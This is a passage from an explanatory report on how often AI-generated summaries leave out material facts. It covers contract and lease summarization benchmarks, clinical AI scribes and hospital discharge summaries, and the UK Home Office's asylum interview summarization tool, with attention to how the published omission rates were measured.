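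Sancheti and colleagues built a system that writes a separate summary for each party. One model labels the sentences that contain an obligation, entitlement or prohibition for that party. A second model takes these sentences two at a time and predicts which one lawyers would consider more important. The system combines the predictions into a ranking and copies up to ten sentences from each category into the summary. The second model was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for always guessing the more common answer.

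Because the system copies whole sentences, it should keep any condition or exception that is in the same sentence as the duty. But it is designed to discard sentences that define terms before it ranks the rest. In the lease from the previous section, this would remove the line that adds the service charge to "rent", so the reader couldn't tell that a tenant who owes only the service charge can't leave early.

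The system also discards sentences that don't name either party. The researchers cite a sentence requiring the apartment to be freshly renovated when the lease ends. This could easily be the most expensive duty in the lease, but the sentence never uses the word "tenant", so the system leaves it out of the tenant's summary. Drafters very often phrase duties this way.

Two legal experts then rated summaries of two leases, with the leases in front of them. On a five-point scale for informativeness, the system's summaries averaged 3.25, summaries built from the lawyers' own rankings 3.17, and sentences picked at random from the right categories 2.96. With so few leases, these differences could easily be noise. Still, the closeness of the random selection's score is a little worrying, because it suggests that an overall impression of a summary, even an expert's, is a weak test of whether it includes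 the most important items.

### Finding a clause when asked

Most tests of language models on contracts involve finding clauses or errors rather than summarizing. In a clause-finding test, the model gets a direct question about each type of clause and doesn't have to fit its answers into a short summary. A model that does well may therefore still omit the same clauses when it summarizes. Poor results are more informative, since a model that can't find an exception when asked probably won't reliably include it in a summary.

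Several of these tests use CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset. It contains 510 commercial contracts in which trained law students, supervised by lawyers, marked the passages relevant to 41 types of clause. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) gave four models the full contracts and asked them to extract every clause of each type or report that there were none.

| Model | Clauses present but missed | Clauses absent but reported | Typical change to conditions in clauses found |
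|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | Added and dropped about equally |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | More often dropped |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | More often added |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | More often dropped |

The model that missed the fewest clauses also invented the most, and the one that missed the most invented the fewest. A low miss rate alone may only mean that a model readily marks clauses as present. Average miss rates also hide poor results on particular types of clause. Llama 3.3, for example, missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts, such as caps on liability.

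Yadav and Gurugubelli used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare each clause the models did find with the passage the annotators had marked. It rejected 51% to 57% of these clauses. The rate was much higher for duties and rights (65% to 74%) than for dates and periods (29% to 35%), which makes sense because a model can misstate a duty's scope, its exceptions or whether it is mandatory, while a date is often a single value.

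Fewer than half of the clauses may be wrong in a way that would matter to a client, because the judge was told to reject an answer for any difference in a condition, number or word expressing a duty. It labeled most of the errors as differences of scope, and some of these may be disagreements about how much text to quote. Nobody compared its labels with a lawyer's.

The labels for conditions are more useful here. Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same overall error rate, 52%, but 23.7% of Qwen3's errors were missing conditions, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.2's. That works out to a missing condition in roughly 12% of the clauses Qwen3 found and 2% or 3% of those GPT-5.2 found. An example would be a non-compete clause that loses the words "within 50 miles". These may be the closest available figures to a rate of lost conditions in contracts, but the task was to extract passages, and shortening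 them could well lose more conditions.

Extra checking did little to correct the content of extracted clauses. In a second experiment, Yadav and Gurugubelli had a smaller model argue over each extraction in several roles, such as skeptic and supporter. This cut the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287, but the number with the wrong content only went from 642 to 641.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on 102 of the CUAD contracts. The four commercial models wrongly answered "no related clause" 1.1% to 7.2% of the time, and the worst open model did so 30.6% of the time. The study doesn't report how often models returned only part of a clause, but its published scores imply that the commercial models returned the whole marked passage for only about 62% to 71% of clauses. So they left out part of a clause far more often than they missed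 one entirely. Some of the omitted text must have been unimportant, but a reader who sees part of a clause has less reason to check the contract than one who sees none of it.

Performance varied greatly by type of clause. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 out of 1 on which law governs the contract, but close to zero on uncapped liability and on the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. A business that doesn't know about the notice deadline may have to pay for another year.

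As with omission rates, the number of misses depends on the unit counted. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) distinguishes between passages, questions about clauses, and contracts. If a lease restricts subletting in two places and a model finds only one, it has found relevant text for the subletting question but missed one of the two passages.

### Finding what is wrong with the contract itself

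Some tests use contracts that are themselves missing terms. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used models to plant flaws in more than 7,500 contracts, including thousands of deleted terms. They cite a US case in which a construction contract had no waiver of consequential damages, leaving one party liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee. Unlike an omission from a summary, a gap like this changes what the parties owe each other.

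The models in the study were small or are now old, and they did badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 96% of one set of contracts with deleted terms, but it also flagged nearly all the intact ones, so its flags would give a reviewer little help in deciding which contracts to read. Its overall accuracy was 50%, and GPT-4o mini's was 34%.

*ContractScrub*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is a benchmark based on the final check that lawyers make before a contract is signed. Experienced lawyers wrote the contracts and put in errors such as misused defined terms and wrong references. Only one of the leading models found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across categories. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning, the benchmark has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, and about half of the items involve listing the terms that a contract defines.

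This is relevant to the loss of duties that drafters spread across a document, though none of it involves summarizing. If a model has trouble tracking defined terms when that is its only task, it seems unlikely to track them reliably while also cutting a contract to a page.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026) measured how many checklist points AI models covered when reviewing template contracts from the Japanese government. Anthropic's Opus covered 47.5% of the points, and every open model covered between 17% and 27%. The checklists come from commentary on the contracts and include consequences for a start-up's later sale or stock market listing, so a model could miss many of the points even if it overlooked nothing in the contract itself.

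## How often do AI-written clinical notes and summaries drop facts?

Researchers have counted omissions far more often in medicine than in contract law. Their studies cover three tasks: writing a note from a consultation, summarizing a hospital stay from staff notes, and answering a clinician's question from a patient's record. It helps to consider these tasks separately because their inputs differ. Much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, a hospital record repeats the same facts many times, and a clinician who asks a question has specified what they want to know.

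### Notes written by GPT-4

The largest manual count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations in which actors played the patients. They tested 18 configurations of prompts and software on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes.

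Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They marked a note sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. They found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. By count, there were about nine omissions for every hallucination.

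An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, which is close to the test for a material omission. By this standard, 44% of the hallucinations were major, but only 16.7% of the omissions were. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is right for any single error, but a doctor who signs a note has to deal with all of its errors, and there were 286 major omissions, or nearly two for every three notes, compared with 84 major hallucinations.

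The 3.45% omission rate also makes the notes look more complete than they were. Its denominator includes transcript sentences that no note should contain, such as greetings, small talk and half-finished sentences. If only a quarter of the transcript sentences had been worth recording, the same omissions would give a rate of about 14%.

The 3.45% figure is an average across 18 configurations, not the rate of any one system. The configurations include prompts that failed badly, notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, and a test that began with notes already known to contain errors. The effects of particular changes are more informative than the average.

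| Change to the method | Major omissions in 25 notes | Minor omissions in 25 notes |
|---|---|---|
| A new template and more detailed style instructions | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| A list of facts first, then a note written from the list | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Revised instructions for notes in a fixed electronic format | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The old prompt told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death". The new style instructions told it to include all important negations, keep quantities, and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

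Surprisingly, having the model list the facts first did not keep it from losing them. It wrote the note from its own list instead of from the transcript, so the information was summarized twice.

Eliminating major omissions is impressive, but the researchers refined their prompts on the same 25 consultations they used to score them, so the results might be worse on new consultations. The researchers also all worked for Tortus AI, and they started from the prompts in its product.

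Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less. The paper's claim to have beaten human error rates is based instead on an earlier study, which found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Different reviewers made that count by their own standards, so the paper's own comparison with clinicians is better evidence.

### A census of three commercial scribes

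Clinics can buy ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three of these products on the same 142 consultations, most of them from public collections and 40 that they wrote themselves. One product wrote two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in all. Of these, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified failure.

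"Failure" covers inventions and mix-ups as well as omissions. Only 143 of the 618 verified findings were omissions, and 15.4% of the notes had at least one.

One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the illness. This happened with both of the product's templates, which suggests that the format caused the omission. Another product's note recorded a prescription but not the patient's answer about allergies. In a third case, the doctor told the patient to get in touch urgently about sudden weight gain, but the note put it with the instruction to book a routine appointment.

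Models did nearly all the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for a single kind of error in most passes, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed these, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed.

The result depends heavily on those instructions. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the candidates from 115 of the notes again, this time asking whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction. It upheld 79.0% of them under this lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. The share of notes with at least one failure was 27.8% under the full strict procedure and 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

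Under strict review, the models upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, because it is difficult to prove that a note should have mentioned something. When a model re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, it found that ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Rejecting those ten may be too lenient, since a doctor who finds nothing under "Allergies" may not read the paragraph that mentions an allergy.

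Two clinicians reviewed separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts. One, an author of the paper, agreed with 20 of the 21 findings the models had upheld. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. But the clinicians also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the 31.3% figure is too low, or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown, and we can't tell which from these samples.

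The researchers have a commercial interest in finding high error rates. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) points out that the lead author's address is at Composo, an AI evaluation company, and that the paper discloses that its authors build evaluation tools commercially. However, they did not test their own product, and they released their prompts and findings so that skeptics can repeat the count.

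The products had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. The census also includes no notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether a doctor would have done better.

### What people find when they check

When people check AI-written notes, most of the errors they find are omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read out scripts based on 11 real appointments while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. The residents then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

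A product's omission share falls when it makes more errors of other kinds, such as inventing facts, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean fewer omissions. The product with the lower share did omit less (33 times against 55), but it also put more irrelevant or misplaced text in its notes (15 times against 4), which lowered its share further.

The highest share of errors that were omissions, 86.3%, comes from Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. They gave ChatGPT-4 a one-line prompt and transcripts of 14 simulated appointments, and counted an average of 23.6 errors per case. They ran each transcript three times, and only 53% of the facts on their checklist were correct in all three runs, so a doctor couldn't learn which facts the model tends to drop and check only those.

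In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of what appear to be the same 14 appointments to five scribes. Omissions averaged 76.3% of errors. The researchers worked from a list of items, so they could also report the share of items omitted. The four commercial scribes omitted between 13.3% and 18.7% on average, and a free one omitted 34.1%.

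The five scribes often lost different facts. All five were right on the same 35.8% of items and failed on the same 4.3%, so the outcome for most items depended on the product. By contrast, Trienes and colleagues found close agreement between models that summarized research papers and meetings. One possible reason for the difference is that scribes also make transcription errors, about a fifth of which ended up in the notes.

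Still, in both studies, AI notes weakened or dropped an urgent plan, so it lost its force in the sense used for the lease. In a simulated case of pneumonia, the doctor wanted to admit the patient to the hospital immediately. One of ChatGPT-4's notes left out the recommendation, and another deferred the decision. The free scribe that Anderson and colleagues tested also wrote that admission "would be considered" and made antibiotics conditional on confirming an infection. The patient had sepsis, and this was the only error in their study that the raters thought could be fatal.

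*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scribes on eight consultations with actors in England. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. As in the study of GPT-4, omissions were less likely to be serious than other errors. Doctors rated 5.3% of omissions as severe, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of severe errors.

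Most of the scribes seemed to write notes of a fixed length. The note for a consultation of about 11 minutes was about as long as the note for a 5-minute one. Notes of a fixed length could easily leave out facts from longer consultations, but longer notes did not reliably have fewer errors.

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis whether each AI draft left out anything they would have included. The physicians answered yes for 64 of 356 notes (18%). In seven notes (2%), they thought the omission could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

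That 18% is probably an undercount. The physicians had no recording to check against and relied on memory, typically about four hours after the appointment. Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors to catch from memory. The physicians at Davis had also volunteered to try the scribe. They left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged.

AI scribes may be more likely to omit some types of information than others. Ontario's Auditor General reported in May 2026 on tests of the 20 scribes the province had approved. According to SmarterArticles, 17 of them missed important details about patients' mental health. Draper and colleagues also advise doctors to check for missing psychosocial details and medications.

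### A missing aspirin allergy

One simulated patient in the test of five scribes was pregnant and had come in because the baby was moving less. The patient mentioned an aspirin allergy. Two scribes left the allergy out of their notes, and Anderson and colleagues counted this among the 13 errors in their study that could cause severe harm or death.

The allergy matters because doctors often prescribe low-dose aspirin in pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Whoever treats the patient next still has a duty to check that a drug is safe for them before prescribing it, but the note lacks the information needed to do so. That clinician might ask about allergies again, but if hurried, might assume the patient has none because the note doesn't mention any.

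The first doctor has a duty to keep an adequate record, and signing the note without the allergy would breach it unless the allergy is already elsewhere in the patient's file. That breach may or may not be malpractice. Asgari and colleagues instructed GPT-4 always to record whether there are drug allergies. This would help here, because a doctor who sees an empty space after "Allergies" can at least tell that something is missing.

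Adding an unsupported fact can be just as dangerous as omitting a real one. In one census consultation, a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies and the answer was inaudible, but one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. If the patient was having a heart attack, a doctor who trusted the note might have withheld aspirin when the patient needed it.

### Summaries of a hospital stay

Studies of hospital stays are more useful for comparing AI with doctors, because a physician has usually written a summary of the same stay. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 stays. Twenty-two physicians then reviewed these narratives and the physician-written originals without knowing which were which. Two hospital doctors checked each pair against all the notes from the stay.

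| Average number per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The model omitted about twice as much as the physicians did, while the difference in hallucinations was small enough to be chance. Reviewers thought five of the physicians' errors could cause permanent harm, and all five were omissions. They thought six of the model's errors could cause permanent harm or worse, and five of those were omissions.

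Despite the extra omissions, the reviewers rated the two sets of narratives about equally for overall quality (3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians) and had no clear preference. They found the model's narratives less comprehensive but more concise and coherent. A hospital that asked its doctors only which version they preferred would not have learned that the model's narratives omitted twice as much.

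The task was also easier than it often is in practice. The stays lasted three to six days, and the researchers excluded patients whose notes were too long for the model they had at the time.

By contrast, senior physicians in a study at NYU Langone Health in New York rated AI summaries more complete than those written by physicians. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a summarizer built into the hospital's record system on 100 admissions. Its summaries scored an average of 3 points higher for completeness on a 10-point scale, but the senior physicians also found more made-up content in them.

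The senior physicians rated the summaries after residents had spent three minutes improving each one, so the ratings compare edited model text with edited physician text. The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. The time limits may also have affected the ratings. Residents and senior physicians had only ten minutes to read each patient's record, which covered a stay of four to eight days, and someone who hasn't absorbed the record can only judge whether a summary looks complete.

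The largest comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, also favors physicians. Eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025, again without knowing who had written them. The median completeness score was 5 out of 5 for physicians and 4.5 for the AI tool, while correctness scores were about the same. Both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it and in 85.3% when the tool had.

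Physicians did better than the models on completeness in two of the three comparisons, and in the third, residents had already edited the texts. This is decent evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 omitted more than physicians did, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which none of these studies tested.

Emergency visits provide a simpler test because the source can be a single note. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 condense doctors' notes of about 800 words into summaries of about 235. Of the 100 summaries, 47% left out something relevant, most often a finding from the physical examination. The older GPT-3.5 wrote summaries more than one and a half times as long, and half of them had omissions.

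One of GPT-4's summaries omitted a possible Tylenol overdose. Another dropped a negation and reported a negative HINTS result as positive. HINTS is a set of eye movement tests that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner ear problem. Williams and colleagues didn't have doctors summarize the same notes, so the 47% can't be compared with a human rate.

### Answers to questions about a record

When a doctor asks a question, the model doesn't have to infer what is important, which removes one likely cause of omissions. But the answer may be scattered across years of notes. The median patient in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) had 400 notes.

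The researchers used a model to extract facts from the records of 68 patients at Stanford. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, with answers based on those facts. Physicians checked the results, and 508 questions remained. The researchers tested nine models on these questions, supplying the record in five ways.

The main measure, fact recall, is the share of facts in the reference answer that the model's answer also contains. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, so the models omitted between 22% and 72% of those facts. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.7, given as many of the patient's most recent notes as it could take in. A typical reference answer has five facts, so even this setup would leave out about one.

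Hallucinations were rare. In a sample of 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers. The answers also contained a good deal of true information that the reference answers did not, so they weren't too short. The models seem to have had trouble finding or choosing the right facts, particularly when they had to combine several documents. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 run its own searches lowered its recall by 0.08.

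Some of the "missing" facts may not have been needed. Cahoon and colleagues found that grading against a single reference answer understates models' performance, because clinicians can reasonably give different answers. An LLM judge did the grading, but it had a list of facts to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census, found that without such a list, judges are close to chance at noticing omissions in clinical notes.

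### Why the rates can't be ranked

An omission rate depends on what researchers count, so these figures can't be ranked, and a rate of 3.45% is not necessarily better than one of 22%. Suppose a consultation transcript has 100 sentences, 20 of which each contain one fact that belongs in the note. The AI scribe leaves out three of these facts and invents one other. Omissions then affect 3% of the transcript's sentences and 15% of the relevant facts, and they make up 75% of the errors. If researchers instead count notes with at least one omission, the rate for this single note is 100%.

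The published figures differ in just this way, and also in who decided that something was missing.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Who or what judged the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | Omitted sentences, out of all transcript sentences | Two doctors per note, with the transcript |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% | Notes with an error of any kind | AI models with orders to reject doubtful findings |
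| Fox and colleagues | 15.4% | Notes with an omission | The same models |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% | Notes with an omission | The patient's own physician, from memory |
| Biro and colleagues | 54% and 83% | Omissions, out of all errors | Residents who had just read out the script |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | Omissions, out of all errors | Raters with a checklist |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13.3% to 34.1% | Omitted items, out of all listed items | Raters with a checklist |
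| San Francisco comparison | 1.75 | Omissions per narrative | Two hospital doctors, with all the notes |
| Williams and colleagues | 47% | Summaries with an omission | Two emergency doctors, with the original note |
| Cahoon and colleagues | 22% to 72% | Omitted facts, out of those in a reference answer | An LLM judge |

Even figures with the same unit may not be comparable. The share of notes with an omission was similar in the census (15.4%) and at Davis (18%). But the models in the census rejected most suspected omissions, while the physicians at Davis could report only what they remembered. Both methods probably miss many omissions, for unrelated reasons, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

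Every clinician-written reference note checked in the companion paper differed materially from the transcript, so using a doctor's note as the standard for everyone wouldn't solve the problem.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the texts have the same sources and the same reviewers, so the doubling of omissions in San Francisco is more informative than the 86.3% from ChatGPT-4. NHS England tells organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but two suppliers' rates are comparable only if both counted the same way. A hospital choosing between two scribes would do better to run both on the same consultations and have the same people check the notes. It would need many notes, since Fox and colleagues estimate that 115 are too few to distinguish two products whose failure rates differ by ten percentage points.

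## What happens when requests and claims are condensed before a decision?

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides whether asylum seekers can stay in the country as refugees. Since April 2026, its officials have had an AI tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, that summarizes a claimant's interview. Campaigners, MPs and the Home Office have published a fair amount about the tool, but none of it shows how often the summaries leave out something important.

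Small details can decide an asylum claim. Officials must look at all the material facts to judge whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group. Suppose a claimant says that soldiers searched the family home twice and asked for the claimant by name the second time. A summary that mentions "two searches of the family home" is accurate, but it omits the best evidence that the soldiers wanted this person and weren't just searching the whole street.

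### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested the tool in two of its decision-making units, for eight weeks from May to June 2024 and another eight from September to October. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 officials used the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, while another 15 worked without it in each period for comparison. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

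Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. That implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72, which is plausible for documents that can run to 50 pages or more. But the time saved is a rough estimate, because the officials reported their own times and the Home Office chose the two units for their availability.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They judged that 9% were inaccurate or had missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Based on the number of logged cases, that was probably about 30 summaries. The Home Office did not report inaccuracies and omissions separately, so the 9% isn't an omission rate. It also did not explain whether the specialists first listed the important facts in each transcript or just read the transcript and summary and looked for problems.

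This screening weakens the pilot's most reassuring result. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from both groups and found that similar shares met the required standard, so the Home Office concluded that the tool did not appear to affect decision quality. But the officials had received only summaries that specialists had approved, so the pilot can't show what happens when an official receives a faulty one.

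The samples were also too small to support firm conclusions. The Home Office doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed, but even if reviewers had scored every logged case, a difference of ten percentage points could have been due to chance. The reviewers' scoring system, Calibre, also has problems. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports that inspectors using Calibre data found 54% of decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile the two.

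After the first eight weeks, 26 officials answered a survey. Most (77%) said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the same survey, it means six people.

Some officials said the tool saved them little time because its summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. References would make false statements much easier to catch, but they would help less with omissions, since a fact that isn't in the summary has no reference to follow.

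### The rollout and the later checks

A week before the tool went live, the Home Office was still relying on the 2024 error rate. In reply to a parliamentary question, the minister responsible gave the pilot's figure of 9% and noted that the tool was not yet in operational use (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

An MP then asked what would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. In a second written answer with the same title, Norris (2026) replied that the tool had become operational on April 27, that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether officials considered every document. Staff were still setting out how to evaluate the tool in use. The main safeguard in the pilot had been a check of the summaries before officials read them, but Norris did not mention any such check.

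Most public information about the months after that comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group worked with two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, and drew on parliamentary questions, two letters from ministers and responses to freedom of information requests. The group reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot.

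Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries and 22% failed. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed that review. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, attributes these results to a freedom of information disclosure rather than the ministers' letters. The article gives the first-stage counts as 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for.

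The second review was for summaries that had failed or that someone had flagged. If its verdict is final, 30 of the 203 summaries, or 15%, were unfit for use. Open Rights Group reports both percentages.

The 0.3% figure is much less certain, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The calculation assumes about 70,000 over four months, based on an average of 17,515 cases handled per month. But the same case can stay open for several months, and Tuckett reports that the number of people waiting for an initial decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. The tool may well have produced far fewer than 70,000 summaries. If it produced 20,000, specialists checked about 1% of them. Either way, officials used nearly all of the summaries without a specialist checking them.

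None of these figures counts omissions separately. The Home Office explained its marking rule in a September response that Illingworth quotes. A summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or lower for consistency, which covers whether it gets the facts right. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a poor relevance score does not make a summary fail.

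A summary could therefore leave out that the soldiers asked for the claimant by name, get a poor score for relevance, and still pass. If it left out enough, specialists might fail it as not useful, but that depends on how they understand "orientation", because a summary can give an official a good general idea of a claim without including the one fact the claim depends on.

The marking rule also makes it hard to compare the live results with the pilot. Missing information alone was enough to remove a summary in 2024, but it isn't in 2026. Under the pilot's standard, summaries whose only fault was an omission would also count as failures, but some that specialists failed just for being unhelpful might not. So Open Rights Group may be right that the error rate has risen, but these figures don't establish it. The relevance scores for the 203 summaries would be more informative than the number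 of failures, and the Home Office presumably has them.

### Do officials read the whole transcript?

The Home Office's main defense of the summaries is that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. A spokesperson gave this explanation to WIRED, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

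This is a reasonable defense if officials read the whole transcript, since people can correct a one-sided impression once they see what was missing, as they did in the experiment about merging two schools. Many officials have also heard the interview themselves, so the summary is partly a reminder for them. In a survey of 252 officials for Tuckett's inspection, 73% said they often or always used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim.

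Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is slightly overstated, because people read a long document faster when they know what it is about. But a 32% saving seems too large to achieve without skipping some of the record.

It isn't clear that the tool has saved time across the whole system. Open Rights Group calculated that initial decisions since April 2026 averaged about 42% fewer per month than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staff shortages or changes in the caseload could explain both, so the tool may still have saved time on individual cases.

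Officials also have strong reasons to hurry. In the inspector's survey, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% said senior managers prioritized the quantity of their output. This suggests that a rule to read everything will compete with pressure to finish, although the survey dates from July 2025, before the rollout, so it can't show how officials use the summaries.

The Home Office has limited means of enforcing the rule. It aims to run routine quality checks on 2% of decisions, and these cover the decision, not the summary. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, states that officials don't have to verify AI output against the original material. This is compatible with what Norris told Parliament, since an official can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. Such an official would decide the claim on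 the full evidence but would have no reason to report an omission. That may be one reason the inbox for reporting bad summaries received only seven reports in four months, although specialists found 30 unfit summaries in a sample of 203.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice an omission. Illingworth points out that claimants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary. The Home Office doesn't tell them that it exists. According to a ministerial answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, officials don't release details of processes or tools to claimants, and the use of AI hasn't changed this.

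### The legal opinion and the inspector

The legal opinion that Open Rights Group published in March 2026 sets out several ways a summary could make an asylum decision unlawful. The lawyers are most concerned that the tool may leave out crucial facts because it writes new text instead of indexing the transcript. An official who relies on the summary could then fail to consider relevant evidence, which is a recognized ground for finding a decision irrational. If the summary contains a mistake, the decision could also rest on an error of fact.

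The lawyers also argue that the Home Office has a legal duty to find out how accurate its tools are and how they affect decisions. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous assessment when claimants say they are fleeing torture or inhuman treatment, as many do. The lawyers doubt that a process in which officials may overlook material facts would be rigorous enough without proper safeguards.

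Most of these conclusions hold only if officials use the summary at the expense of the transcript. In March, the lawyers could find no clear guidance that officials should consider all the original material. Norris's answer in April addresses part of that criticism, assuming the instructions to officials match it.

The lawyers were firmer about secrecy. They think claimants have a right to know about the tool and to receive its output, and that failing to tell them is likely unlawful. Alsherif and Deen say the opinion concludes that the tools themselves are likely unlawful, which is a stronger claim than the lawyers make in their own summary. A campaigning organization hired the lawyers, and a court could disagree with them.

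The lawyers also argue that, because an official's task is to assess the material facts, the Home Office should judge quality by how well the tool identifies those facts and how often it leaves them out. The pilot looked at whether the final decisions met the required standard. Good decisions are weak evidence that the summaries were complete, because an official who read the transcript carefully could reach a good decision despite a bad summary.

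Open Rights Group also argues that summarizing an asylum case necessarily involves omission and selection. An official's own notes leave things out too, so this argument alone can't show that the tool is worse. No one seems to have compared the two. But an official who starts from the tool's summary hasn't seen the omitted material, which they would have seen when making their own notes.

Outsiders can't easily get the evidence that would settle these questions. In June 2026, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the Home Office to withhold requested information about how it had evaluated its pilots, partly because the information concerned the formulation of government policy and partly because it had been provided in confidence.

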